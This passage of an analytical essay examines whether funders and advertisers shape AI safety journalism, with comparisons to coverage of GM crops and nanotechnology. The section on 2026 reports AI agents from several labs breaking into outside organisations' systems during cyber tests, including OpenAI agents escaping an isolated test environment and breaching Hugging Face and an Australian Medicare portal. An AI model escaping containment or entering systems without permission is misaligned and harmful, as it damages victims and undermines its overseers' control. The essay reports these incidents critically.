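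Disclosure has been uneven in other ways. Stories supported by a Tarbell grant often end with a line naming Tarbell, but few readers would know from it that most of the money comes from Coefficient Giving. The media newsletter Breaker raised the question of disclosure over a *Time* cover story about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Harry Booth, who co-wrote the story and whom Tarbell lists among its fellows, had spent three days at Anthropic's headquarters. Readers of such a story need to know whether Tarbell was still paying the reporter, since it sometimes funds a second year, and whether Tarbell's donors have an interest in the company.

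At least two of the funders have invested in Anthropic. When the company announced a $124 million funding round in May 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and Moskovitz as another participant. The Dossier calls Moskovitz a major shareholder but gives no figure, while Tani writes more cautiously that Moskovitz's foundation has ties to Anthropic.

An investor in Anthropic could profit from stories that damage OpenAI, its main competitor. The effect of general alarm about AI on such an investor is harder to predict, because it could put customers off all AI products or lead to regulations that Anthropic can meet more easily than its competitors can. Tani, who thinks editors should be wary of the fellowship, also says that fellows have produced scoops critical of both companies and some stories favourable to AI.

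### Do Tarbell's reporters write differently?

The *Examiner* reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It gave no percentages and didn't compare the fellows with other reporters. Its list of topics also included deepfakes, cheating, bigoted chatbots and data centres' energy use, all of which reporters without Tarbell's support cover constantly. The *Examiner* conceded that a few stories were about AI's benefits. For example, the fellow at the *South China Morning Post* wrote about a company that said AI had made its research more efficient. A few days later, the same fellow wrote about a study of chatbots that flatter their users.

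Nobody appears to have published a proper comparison of Tarbell fellows' coverage with that of other reporters. The Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Fellowship, which gives nine journalists up to $25,000 each in 2026–27, could serve as a comparison group. In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the center complains that technology companies are pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives" and asks for reporting on present harms such as surveillance. If Tarbell's fellows wrote much more about losing control of AI than Pulitzer's did, that would suggest a funder's outlook affects coverage. It would not show whether the funder changed reporters' minds or picked reporters who already agreed with it.

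A better test would use difference-in-differences, comparing how coverage changes in newsrooms after a fellow arrives with how it changes over the same period in similar newsrooms that have no fellow. If safety's share of AI articles rose more where fellows worked, the fellows would seem to be the cause. But that wouldn't show slant, because a newsroom that hires a reporter to cover any subject will publish more about it, whoever pays the salary. To detect slant, researchers would have to compare how fellows and their colleagues covered the same events, such as a model launch or a new bill.

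The work reporters do after leaving Tarbell's payroll could also be informative. Understanding AI's *We're building a different kind of AI newsroom* announced that the newsletter would start paying Kai Williams, whose work Tarbell had supported until then. His editor and beat presumably stayed much the same, so a sudden change in the stories he chooses would be interesting. One reporter's case would prove little, but Tarbell says 42% of its full-time fellows have gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets, which should provide more cases.

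None of these comparisons tests whether outlets protect their funders, as small newspapers seem to have protected car dealers. Researchers would need to check whether newsrooms with fellows are gentler on Coefficient Giving, Tallinn and Anthropic than newsrooms without them. *Politico* has run several critical stories about Coefficient Giving that could be used in such a comparison. A newsroom that hopes for another free reporter next year has some reason to avoid offending Tarbell, but less than a small newspaper has to avoid offending its largest advertiser.

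Tarbell was too small to have had much effect on AI news in the years that the article counts cover. Allaham and colleagues' six-country search found about 63,000 AI articles a year on news sites. If each of Tarbell's seven fellows in 2024 wrote 50 articles, which is a guess, they produced about 0.6% of that total. Even if all of their articles had mentioned existential risk, they would have made up only about a fifth of the 2.8% of articles that did. Tarbell wants to support 10,000 stories by 2030. Spread evenly over five years, those would equal about 3% of AI news a year at the old volume, slightly more than the share that mentioned existential risk.

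## How biotechnology and nanotechnology risks were covered before AI

Newspapers printed few stories about the risks of genetically modified crops or nanotechnology, even though advertisers and funders had relatively little at stake in either. The two cases are therefore useful comparisons for judging whether advertisers or funders have affected AI safety coverage. The companies that developed modified crops sold seed to farmers, so they had little reason to advertise in the *New York Times*. Nanotechnology, which makes materials and devices on a scale of billionths of a metre, is used in products as different as sunscreen and paint, and no single industry stood to lose from stories about its dangers.

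### Genetically modified crops in two newspapers

*Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) counted 767 articles about plant biotechnology in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* between 1978 and 2004, including letters and opinion pieces. That is about 14 a year in each newspaper. The table shows when the articles appeared and who wrote them. Its breakdown by type of writer leaves out foreign correspondents, news agencies, letter writers and people whose speciality the researchers could not identify.

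| Period | Articles | Per year | Science writers | Business reporters | Political and general reporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–87 | 86 | 9 | 37.6% | 14.1% | 1.2% |
| 1988–94 | 99 | 14 | 23.4% | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| 1995–97 | 33 | 11 | 15.2% | 27.3% | none |
| 1998–99 | 139 | 70 | 15.1% | 25.2% | 1.4% |
| 2000–02 | 305 | 102 | 9.1% | 32.1% | 12.1% |
| 2003–04 | 105 | 53 | 3.8% | 40.0% | 1.9% |

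Coverage first rose slightly in 1986 and 1987, when the Reagan administration was deciding how to regulate the technology. It then fell below 20 articles a year for most of the 1990s, even though regulators approved the first modified tomato in 1994 and Monsanto, the largest company in the field, grew rapidly. In 1999, a letter in the journal *Nature* reported that monarch butterflies had died after eating pollen from modified corn in a laboratory. Coverage rose that year and peaked in 2000. This is roughly the pattern Downs's cycle predicts.

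An earlier study by Nisbet and Lewenstein (2002) also found that American coverage of biotechnology was light and mostly positive at first. According to Eyck (2005), in *The media and public opinion*, the study's main finding was that coverage both reflected policy decisions and affected them.

### Modified corn in taco shells

The 2000 peak in coverage came from StarLink, a genetically modified corn that regulators had approved only as animal feed because its added protein might cause allergic reactions in people. Larry Bohlen, an environmental campaigner, suspected that it had got into human food. A coalition of campaign groups paid a laboratory to test Taco Bell taco shells, and the laboratory found StarLink in them. Bohlen searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be interested and chose Marc Kaufman of the *Washington Post*. Kaufman checked the claim with government scientists,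 and the *Post* printed his story on page two on 18 September 2000.

Four days later Kraft recalled the shells, and the *New York Times* first covered the story, on the front of its business section. Other food companies recalled millions of boxes. Aventis, which had developed StarLink, dismissed three executives and put its crop division up for sale. In December, news reports revealed that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had known since 1997 that the corn was in human food.

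Newspapers did not treat the story as a political scandal, even though it involved a familiar product, an official failure and a possible cover-up. Business reporters wrote more of the articles than any other group. The two newspapers together printed only eight front-page articles on plant biotechnology in 2000. A keyword search for that year found 155 articles on the subject, compared with 324 on the Human Genome Project, 463 on defective Firestone tyres and 774 on Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute. Coverage was limited partly because the recalls came during a close presidential election and the dispute that followed over the Florida vote count.

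### Regulators, politicians and the reporters who follow them

Nisbet and Huge attribute the modest coverage mainly to the kind of institution handling the issue. When a technical agency makes the decisions, it mostly hears from companies, scientists and officials, who argue in technical terms about matters such as whether a protein causes allergies. Science and business reporters cover these arguments in the same terms. Because one study leads to another, their stories rarely have a natural ending, so the reporters wait for a new report, product or merger to write about.

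People who dislike the agency's decisions therefore try to move the issue to Congress or the White House by stressing ethics, conflict or uncertainty. If they succeed, political reporters start covering it. Coverage grows because newspapers employ more political reporters than science writers and give them more space, and because a political fight gives them opposing sides and an upcoming vote to write about. The added coverage draws in more interest groups, until politicians reach an agreement and hand the details back to an agency.

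In 1986 the Reagan administration, fearing that Congress might pass a special law on biotechnology, divided responsibility for it among the EPA, the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Agriculture. The agencies would judge each product by its short-term risks to health and the environment, not by whether it was genetically modified. Social and ethical objections no longer counted, and attention fell soon afterwards. In Europe, consumer, labour and environmental groups had more say from the start, and the resulting regulations were much stricter.

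By contrast, in 2001 embryonic stem cell research became a political fight, and the same two newspapers printed nearly 500 articles about it. Political and general reporters wrote 25% of them, about twice their share of plant biotechnology articles in 2000–02.

The change of reporters explains less than it may seem to. Other writers still produced about 375 of the 500 stem cell articles in 2001, more than the 305 articles that all writers combined produced about plant biotechnology in three years. Political reporters also covered modified crops much as their colleagues did. Nisbet and Huge scored each article 0, 1 or 2 for how prominent a theme was, and political strategy and conflict averaged 0.51 in political reporters' articles, 0.46 in business reporters' and 0.40 in science writers'. The institution may matter more because it produces events to report than because it changes who reports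 them. Causation could also run the other way, with politicians taking up an issue because newspapers already cover it heavily.

The difference between science and business reporters was larger. Scientific uncertainty, which includes unknown risks to health and the environment, averaged 1.30 in science writers' articles and 0.82 in business reporters'. (The measure also counts articles that dismiss critics' claims as unsound, so a high score doesn't always mean that an article warned of risks.) Between the first period and the last, science writers' share of the coverage fell from 37.6% to 3.8%, while business reporters' share rose from 14.1% to 40.0%. A technology that becomes commercially important can therefore get more coverage in total but less attention to its risks in the average article.

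### Nanotechnology risks

Nanotechnology received even less coverage. In 2000 the *Times* and the *Post* together mentioned it in 33 articles, compared with 24 on alien abductions, UFOs and Roswell.

For *A Longitudinal Study of Newspaper and Wire Service Coverage of Nanotechnology Risks*, Friedman and Egolf (2011) searched 20 American newspapers, nine British and Irish ones and two news agencies for 2000 to 2009. They found 367 articles that mentioned a risk to health or the environment, 248 from the United States and 119 from Britain and Ireland. That is 36.7 a year, or slightly more than one per outlet. A rough search for "nanotechnology" in the same outlets returned more than 6,200 articles, so about 5.9% of articles on the subject mentioned such a risk. The share of AI articles that mentioned system failures in 2022–24 was similar, at 7.6%, although the two studies defined risk differently.

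Only 4.1% of the risk articles, about 15 in ten years, appeared on a front page. The Wilson Center's *Nanotechnology Doesn't Make News* describes a separate survey in which 24% of American news items about nanotechnology mentioned a risk, most often the risk of losing money on an investment. *Risk perception of nanotechnology*, a study for Germany's federal risk assessment institute (BfR), found about 212 articles a year in the newspapers and magazines it examined, and risks were also a minor theme in those.

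According to Friedman and Egolf, the release of a report, another event or a statement by a well-known person prompted 68.5% of the American risk articles and 58% of the British ones. They identified ten occasions when several articles appeared together:

- Prince Charles raised concerns about nanotechnology in April 2003 (six articles).
- In March 2004 a scientist announced that carbon particles called buckyballs had damaged the brains of fish (six).
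- In July 2004 Prince Charles wrote a newspaper column (eight) and Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a major report (seven).
- The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, published a report on regulation in January 2006 (five).
- That spring, a German company recalled a bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano after customers fell ill (six).
- Environmental groups then petitioned the American government about sunscreens and skin creams (seven).
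- In November 2006 the EPA announced that makers of products containing nanosilver would have to provide evidence of safety (six).
- The city of Berkeley, California, agreed to regulate businesses that used nanoparticles at the end of 2006 (six).
- A study in May 2008 found that one type of carbon nanotube could pose health risks like those of asbestos (seven).
- A British royal commission called for more testing and tighter rules in November 2008 (seven).

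These clusters add up to 71 articles, about a fifth of the total. Most of the other subjects, including many scientific studies, appeared in one outlet and received no further coverage.

Early coverage was often about "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-replicating robots might escape and consume everything on Earth. It appeared in 41.2% of the British risk articles and 9.3% of the American ones, largely because of Prince Charles. From about 2004, reporters wrote more about laboratory studies and then about regulation, which 43.6% of all the risk articles mentioned. Three-quarters of those articles reported calls for new or tighter rules, so newspapers covered proposals more often than what governments had done.

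### How coverage can stay thin without pressure

The first obstacle to coverage of both technologies was the lack of visible victims. StarLink got much more attention than earlier biotechnology stories when companies recalled food that readers might have had in their kitchens, although nobody had shown that the food made anyone ill. Of the ten nanotechnology occasions, only the Magic Nano recall involved people who had fallen ill.

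In August 2009, reports appeared that two workers had died and five had become seriously ill at a Chinese paint factory that used nanoparticles. The *Telegraph* in Britain and the news agency Reuters covered the incident, but none of the American newspapers in the study did. Friedman and Egolf guess that American editors were not interested, despite the deaths, because the incident was far away, happened at work and involved a technology few readers knew about.

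When a risk has no victims, reporters usually learn of it from a study or a warning, so a shortage of independent sources could keep coverage down. Priest (1994) warned in *Structuring public debate on biotechnology* that institutional sources dominated newspaper coverage and that the coverage dealt with a narrow range of issues. But nanotechnology reporters had plenty of independent scientists to quote. In the articles Friedman and Egolf studied, university scientists and engineers were the most common sources of warnings, ahead of environmental groups. They were also the most common sources of reassurance.

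Organisations that kept producing new material may have been scarce. The Wilson Center's Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies issued reports, held press conferences and testified in Congress. American news stories about nanotechnology's risks rose from 36 in 2005 to 57 in 2006, according to the project's *Nanotechnology Regulators Make News*, and the project was one of the main voices in them. It doesn't account for the whole increase, because the EPA, Berkeley and the environmental groups also made news that year.

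A study or report usually makes news for one day. Friedman and Egolf complain that readers therefore could not follow how the evidence on a risk was changing. A critic at Knight Science Journalism, a site that reviews science reporting, replied, "That's news for you." Newspapers do treat most subjects this way, but politics gives reporters further events to cover, such as hearings, amendments and votes. Modified crops and nanotechnology produced few such events.

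Conflict and a deadline may be enough to attract news coverage, even without danger or a fight in Congress. In 2000, two teams were racing to map the human genome, and reporters covered them almost like rival armies or sports teams. After both teams published their results, coverage fell from 324 articles in 2000 to 80 in 2004, although the research continued and many policy questions remained open.

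### What this does to the advertising explanation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how little thin coverage of AI safety reveals about advertisers if coverage of new technologies' risks is usually thin anyway. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that advertisers substantially reduced AI safety coverage. Suppose also that coverage would be thin 90% of the time if they did and 80% of the time if they did not. After learning that coverage was thin, the person should raise the estimate to

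(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.82 ≈ 22%

The estimate hardly changes. The calculation is not evidence against advertiser influence either, because objections from advertisers can further reduce coverage of a subject that newspapers would neglect anyway.

The StarLink case is harder to explain by advertising. Food companies and supermarkets advertise to newspaper readers, and Kraft, Kellogg's and Safeway all had to recall products. Coverage peaked when these companies had the most to lose. It might have been even heavier without their advertising, as the study of car recalls suggests.

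*Mass media framing of biotechnology news* (Marks, Kalaitzandonakes and colleagues, 2007) examined 12 years of coverage in the United States and Britain. Media in both countries presented medical uses of biotechnology more positively than agricultural ones, although the techniques are the same. Drug companies' advertising could explain the difference in the United States, but it is a poor explanation for Britain, where companies may not advertise prescription medicines to the public. A simpler explanation is that readers can imagine needing gene therapy, while farmers and seed companies seemed to get most of the benefit from modified corn.

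The evidence is better that advertising affects coverage indirectly, through the size of the newsroom. The average American article on nanotechnology risks shrank from 1,188 words in 2004 to 554 in 2009, when the number of articles also halved, to 17. By then almost all the American science writers who had produced these articles had left their newspapers or news agencies. British newspapers had not cut back as much, and their articles averaged 988 words in 2009. Friedman and Egolf blame the decline on shrinking space and the loss of specialists, though 2009 also had none of the reports or announcements that had led to clusters of articles in earlier years.

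But advertising money for science pages did not guarantee stories about risk. The *New York Times*'s weekly science section carried five or six pages of advertising in the 1980s and 1990s but an average of two in 2000, according to a study summarised by the Society of Environmental Journalists. Coverage of modified crops was low for most of the years when advertising was high, and it peaked in 2000. The comparison is loose, because most of the 2000 articles ran outside the science section. Some publishers also started science sections without waiting for advertisers. The Scientist's *Is More News Better?* reports that the number of American newspapers with a weekly science section grew from 19 to 66 in two years, despite a lack of advertising.

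### Whether thin coverage was proportionate

An editor could argue that newspapers may have given the risks of modified crops and nanotechnology about as much space as they deserved, since neither had caused much known harm by the time these studies ended. The figures for 2000 give this argument some support. The *Times* and the *Post* printed 155 articles on plant biotechnology and 158 on food poisoning, which kills thousands of Americans a year, so modified crops got too much attention that year if judged by deaths.

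But editors in 2000 could not know how much harm would follow. A 1% chance of 100,000 deaths has the same expected toll as 1,000 certain deaths, yet 99 times out of 100 the first risk comes to nothing. Light coverage looks wise in hindsight when that happens, but stories about untested products are most useful to readers before anyone has been hurt. Scientific bodies took the risks of nanotechnology seriously at the time. According to Friedman and Egolf, the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering recommended suspending the use of nanoparticles in sunscreens and cosmetics until more research was done. In 2005 the American National Academies said it was very important to identify the technology's negative aspects before products reached the market.

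The argument also assumes that coverage follows harm, but nanotechnology coverage followed it poorly. Grey goo had harmed nobody and appeared in 49 British articles, while the deaths at the Chinese paint factory appeared in no American newspaper in the study. The total amount of coverage may have been about right, but partly by luck, because newspapers were responding more to reports, recalls and a prince's remarks than to the size of the danger.

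## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents as a test of advertiser influence

Newspapers wrote about nanotechnology's risks mainly in response to events such as a report, a recall or a prince's remarks. AI safety had a series of such events in 2026. AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks without a person directing each step, entered outside organisations' computers without permission while OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing them. Researchers could use these incidents, like car recalls, to check whether outlets wrote less about the companies that paid them. But they can do this only after an incident becomes public, which took months in most of these cases.

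### How each incident became public

Each gap in the table runs from the start of the break-in to the day the public learned of it. Where only the month is known, the table gives the shortest and longest possible gaps.

| Company | Whose systems its agents entered | When | Became public | Who revealed it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 16 July | The victim | 7 days |
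| OpenAI | Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 23 September | The victim (the Australian government) | 97 days |
| Anthropic | Three organisations | April to July | 30 July | The company | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| Meta | One company | Not given | 5 August | A news site, The Information | Unknown |
| Google | Three companies | May | 18 September | The *Wall Street Journal* | 110–140 days |

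Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent but said the company didn't know which model had powered it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) dates the activity to 9–13 July. On 20 July, with the model not yet publicly identified, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) called it one of the first documented cases of an AI agent driving a cyberattack. OpenAI (2026) announced the next day, 12 days after the activity began, that its own models were responsible.

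That announcement led to most of the other discoveries. According to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July, found three incidents by the next day, told the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the incidents publicly on 30 July. It reviewed 141,006 test sessions.

Irregular, a cybersecurity firm that ran the tests for Anthropic, Meta and Google, told the affected AI companies about the problem in late July, as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports. The Information, citing sources, reported Meta's incident on 5 August, and Meta confirmed it the same day, according to The Straits Times' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*.

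Google took longer to disclose its three incidents. It decided not to announce them because they had caused no damage, and confirmed them only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that the confirmation came on Friday, 18 September.

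The gaps in the table are almost as long for Anthropic as for Google, but most of that time passed before either company knew what its model had done. Anthropic published a week after it found the first signs. Google said nothing for seven or eight weeks after Irregular told it, and went public only because a newspaper had found out.

The Medicare case is the best documented, because the Australian government later released almost 100 pages of e-mails and text messages. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance programme, and an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes its statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on those messages, which divides the 97 days into three parts:

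1. OpenAI had documented the break-in by 12 August, at most 54 days after it happened.
2. It e-mailed the agency that runs the portal on 10 September, at least 29 days later. The e-mail went to an address for tips from the public, and nobody there noticed it until the next afternoon.
3. The government announced the break-in 14 days after the e-mail. The prime minister's office had needed nine of those days just to hear about it.

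Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all." His complaint was fair, but his own government then waited another two weeks to tell the public.

### Who knew, and what they chose to tell

The agents entered the systems of nine organisations. Hugging Face is the only one known to have noticed by itself. Two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case did not know until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published. The Australian government's systems also failed to detect the break-in. A reporter who called these victims in June to ask about rogue AI agents would have learned nothing about the break-ins.

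Newspapers printed nothing about the Anthropic and Google incidents in May and June because the evidence was in test records that the companies had not yet read. Advertising and news values had nothing to do with it. From late July, Google and Irregular knew about the Gemini break-ins but most reporters did not, and even a newsroom with unlimited money and no advertisers would have needed a source to report them.

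It is unclear how much of the news coverage depended on Hugging Face detecting the attack. OpenAI says its own security team had also discovered the unusual activity, so the attack might have become public anyway. But The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* says it is unclear whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI found the Medicare break-in during a review that it began after the Hugging Face attack had made headlines, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, reporters might have learned of the other incidents much later, or never.

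Companies also controlled many of the details once an incident was public. The Record points out that OpenAI's first account left out what data its agents had reached and how long they had been inside, and that it differed materially from Hugging Face's account of how the agents got in. Google and Irregular withheld the names of the three companies and the version of Gemini. Google says the model stopped in each case when it detected that it had reached a real company. That claim makes the incidents sound much milder, and outsiders have no obvious way to check it.

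Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, examined the Hugging Face attack and published a 91-page analysis on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own 37-page report. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. Axios's *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes events on both sides of that window, including the earlier warning signs and a further weakness that the agents identified on 19 July in a machine underlying their test environment. At least some of this came from OpenAI's own report, so the company disclosed some of what happened outside the window. Still, reporters had to rely largely on OpenAI to learn what it could have known in June, which was the most awkward question.

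Companies do have reasons to disclose incidents. The messages from Canberra show officials worrying that OpenAI would announce the Medicare break-in before the government was ready. Whoever announces an incident first can choose how to frame it, so an incident known to several parties is harder to keep quiet. A company that has disclosed its own incidents also has reason to want its competitors to disclose theirs, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other AI companies to do similar reviews.

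A law could make these disclosures routine. The day after OpenAI came forward, Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) quoted Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, who called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents. AI companies would then be in roughly the same position as carmakers, who can't choose whether the public hears about a recall. The rule would also make advertiser influence easier to study, because every outlet would get the same notice on the same day.

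### Comparing articles with payments

For the incidents that did become public, the test could work like this:

1. Choose a few dozen outlets and record what each one earned from each of the four companies in the two years before 16 July 2026, as a share of its revenue. Advertising and licensing fees should be separate, because an advertiser can leave sooner. Later payments don't belong in the figures, since a company might spend less with an outlet because of how it covered the incident.
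2. Count the articles that each outlet's own staff wrote about each incident in the 14 days after it became public. With an equal window, the July incidents don't get extra weeks in which to collect articles.
3. Use the outlet's coverage of the other companies, and other outlets' coverage of all four, to estimate how many articles it would have printed if the money made no difference.
4. See whether the shortfall is larger where the payments were larger.

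This is the car recall study's design with AI companies in place of carmakers. It is only a proposal so far, and all the counts in the table below are invented. The OpenAI counts cover the Hugging Face attack but not the Medicare case.

| Outlet | Which company pays it | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 40 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| B | OpenAI | 21 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
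| C | Google | 20 | 8 | 4 | 4 |

C printed slightly fewer articles about OpenAI than B did, even though OpenAI doesn't pay C. But C is a smaller outlet and printed less about every company, so a reader who looked only at the OpenAI column would suspect the wrong outlet.

We can estimate how much smaller by looking at each outlet's coverage of the companies that don't pay it. B printed 30 articles about the three companies that don't pay it, three-quarters of A's 40. If it had treated OpenAI the same way, it would have printed three-quarters as many articles about OpenAI as A, which also printed 40 of those. That would be 30 articles, but B printed 21, or 30% fewer. C printed 32 articles about the companies that don't pay it, half of A's 64, so one would expect it to print half of A's 16 about Google, or eight, but it printed four.

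These shortfalls could be due to chance. If articles appeared independently at a steady average rate, an outlet that would normally print eight would print four or fewer about 10% of the time, and one that would normally print 30 would print 21 or fewer about 5% of the time. Real coverage varies more than this, because one article often leads to another. The test therefore needs many outlets that receive payments. If 20 outlets like C were each expected to print eight articles about the company that pays them, the expected total would be 160. Chance alone would rarely change that total by more than about 25, while a real shortfall of 30% would reduce it by 48.

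### Severity

Some of the incidents were much more serious than others. According to Axios, OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's models had also broken out of an isolated test environment, while the models at Anthropic, Meta and Google already had internet access because of a configuration mistake. A newspaper that wrote five times as much about OpenAI as about Meta could simply have been using good judgement.

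The calculation allows for this as long as all outlets respond to severity in the same way, because A also wrote five times as much about OpenAI as about Meta. It goes wrong when outlets respond differently. Suppose A is a specialist technology site whose readers use Hugging Face every day, B is a general newspaper, and general newspapers that received no money from any of the four companies printed 0.7 articles about OpenAI for each article about the other three. Then B's expected number of articles about OpenAI is 0.7 × 30 = 21, which is what it printed, so the apparent influence of OpenAI's money disappears.

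Researchers should therefore compare newspapers with newspapers and technology sites with technology sites. This is hard because so many of the big general publishers have a deal with one AI company, a lawsuit against another, or both.

Australian outlets would also naturally give the Medicare break-in more space than American ones, whoever advertises with them, so it probably makes sense to compare its coverage only among Australian outlets. Australia's deputy prime minister called its impact "relatively minor", and OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. But the prime minister announced it in New York during the United Nations General Assembly, and the victim was a health programme that covers the whole country.

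### Novelty

Hugging Face's disclosure was startling partly because it came first. When Gold (2026) reported the third company's case for CNN in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, she opened by adding Meta to an existing list. If each new company's case drew 60% as many articles as the one before, and OpenAI's drew 100, then Anthropic's would draw 60, Meta's 36 and Google's about 22. Anyone who compared these totals could easily conclude that newspapers were protecting Google, even though the order of the cases explained the whole difference.

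The comparison with other outlets also controls for this fatigue, but only if all outlets lose interest at the same rate. A specialist site might cover all four companies, while a local newspaper with one technology reporter stops after the second. Many small publishers have received grants from Google, so if small publishers also lose interest sooner, their thin coverage of the Gemini break-ins would look like a result of the grants.

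Timing could push the count the other way, because Google confirmed its incidents the month AI safety coverage surged, when editors were looking for more such stories. Outlets that joined the surge late would have treated Google differently from those that had covered the subject since July.

### How the news came out

An outlet that breaks a story usually keeps writing about it. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed Google's incidents, and its owner, News Corp, licenses articles to OpenAI and Meta. If the *Journal* wrote more about Google's break-ins than one would expect from its coverage of the other companies, that might look like a favour to OpenAI and Meta, even if the paper was only following up its own exclusive. The simplest remedy is to leave out each outlet's count for any story it broke.

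Disclosure also reduces the work a story takes to report. Anthropic's detailed post was an information subsidy, while the *Journal* had to find out about Google's incidents and question the company. A company that publishes everything may therefore get more bad press than one that says as little as possible. This affects all outlets, especially those with the fewest reporters, which may also depend most on a single advertiser.

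Reprints also complicate the count. The *Daily Maverick* in South Africa ran Reuters' article on Anthropic, *The Straits Times* in Singapore ran a different Reuters article on Meta, and the website of Local News 8, an American station, ran Gold's CNN report. Counting reprints as ordinary articles would partly measure which outlets subscribe to which news service. Excluding them would also be a mistake, because declining to run an agency story about an advertiser takes no effort and draws no attention. Researchers could count them separately.

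Counting articles also gives equal weight to very different ones. The Record's list of what OpenAI had left out counts as one article, and so does a rewrite of OpenAI's post. An outlet that wanted to spare a licensing partner could use rewrites to maintain its usual number of articles, so the researchers should also record whether each article contains a fact or source that the company did not supply. If paid outlets printed the usual number of articles but fewer with such facts or sources, that would be better evidence of influence than a small shortfall in the total.

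### Gathering the data

Finding the articles is the easier part, and the OECD's incident monitor might help. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) treats Anthropic's three break-ins as one event, which suits the test because Anthropic disclosed all three together.

The payments are harder to measure because OpenAI's spending on advertising in a particular newspaper is usually private. Researchers would have to rely on estimates from firms that track advertising. Payment data also wouldn't show other kinds of dependence, such as the large share of readers that Google sends to many outlets.

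Even complete data would leave out the period before each story broke. The Information had sources for the Meta incident, and the *Journal* learned of Google's while Google was still keeping quiet. If another outlet received the same tip in August and dropped it because Google was a good advertising customer, the data would not show this, since almost no other outlet was publishing anything then either. The count begins only on the day the news came out, when that outlet could start covering the story as fully as everyone else.

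## The extinction warnings of 2023 and the resignation of September 2026

AI agents broke into several organisations' systems in the summer of 2026, but the biggest rise in AI safety coverage came after 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher, resigned from Anthropic. Two public warnings in the spring of 2023 had set off an earlier wave of coverage. Comparing the two waves helps show what brings the subject into general news, and how much coverage can grow while the money passing between AI companies and publishers stays about the same.

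### The warnings of 2023

In March 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technology executives signed an open letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 people had signed it, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI research.

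According to CJR's *Q&A* (2023), the signatories kept the statement to 22 words because they didn't all agree on what the danger looked like or how to stop it. The brevity made signatures easier to collect but left reporters little to write about after the first day, since the statement proposed no law, test or deadline. The March letter had demanded a moratorium, but Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning* pointed out that it had still not happened when the statement came out.

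Coverage of AI in general "exploded" in 2023 and outpaced coverage of cryptocurrency, according to Straight Arrow News. The press had already been writing about extinction. A search of the Nexis news database, reported in a University of Nottingham blog post, found more than 2,000 English-language articles on AI and existential risk between 2005 and 2023, an average of little more than 100 a year. About 200 of them were in British newspapers. The numbers began to climb around 2017.

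The tone of AI coverage also changed. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares articles from before and after ChatGPT's release, using software to find language that evokes standard situations, such as a warning or a danger. Warnings made up a much larger share of these situations after the release. Reporters also referred more often to "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without saying which ones.

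Nobody seems to have published a monthly count showing how quickly the 2023 wave of coverage faded, but the average for a longer period limits how long it could have lasted. Allaham and colleagues found existential risk in 2.8% of AI articles over the 34 months from January 2022 to October 2024. If every month had the same number of AI articles, and no article outside the peak mentioned the subject, a share of 10% could have lasted nine or ten months at most, and the real peak was probably much shorter.

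### The complaint about present harms

In June 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. *Big bang, low bar*, which disputes the editorial, also cites a *Washington Post* piece that called the danger purely hypothetical. Some scholars make the same complaint about governments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible.

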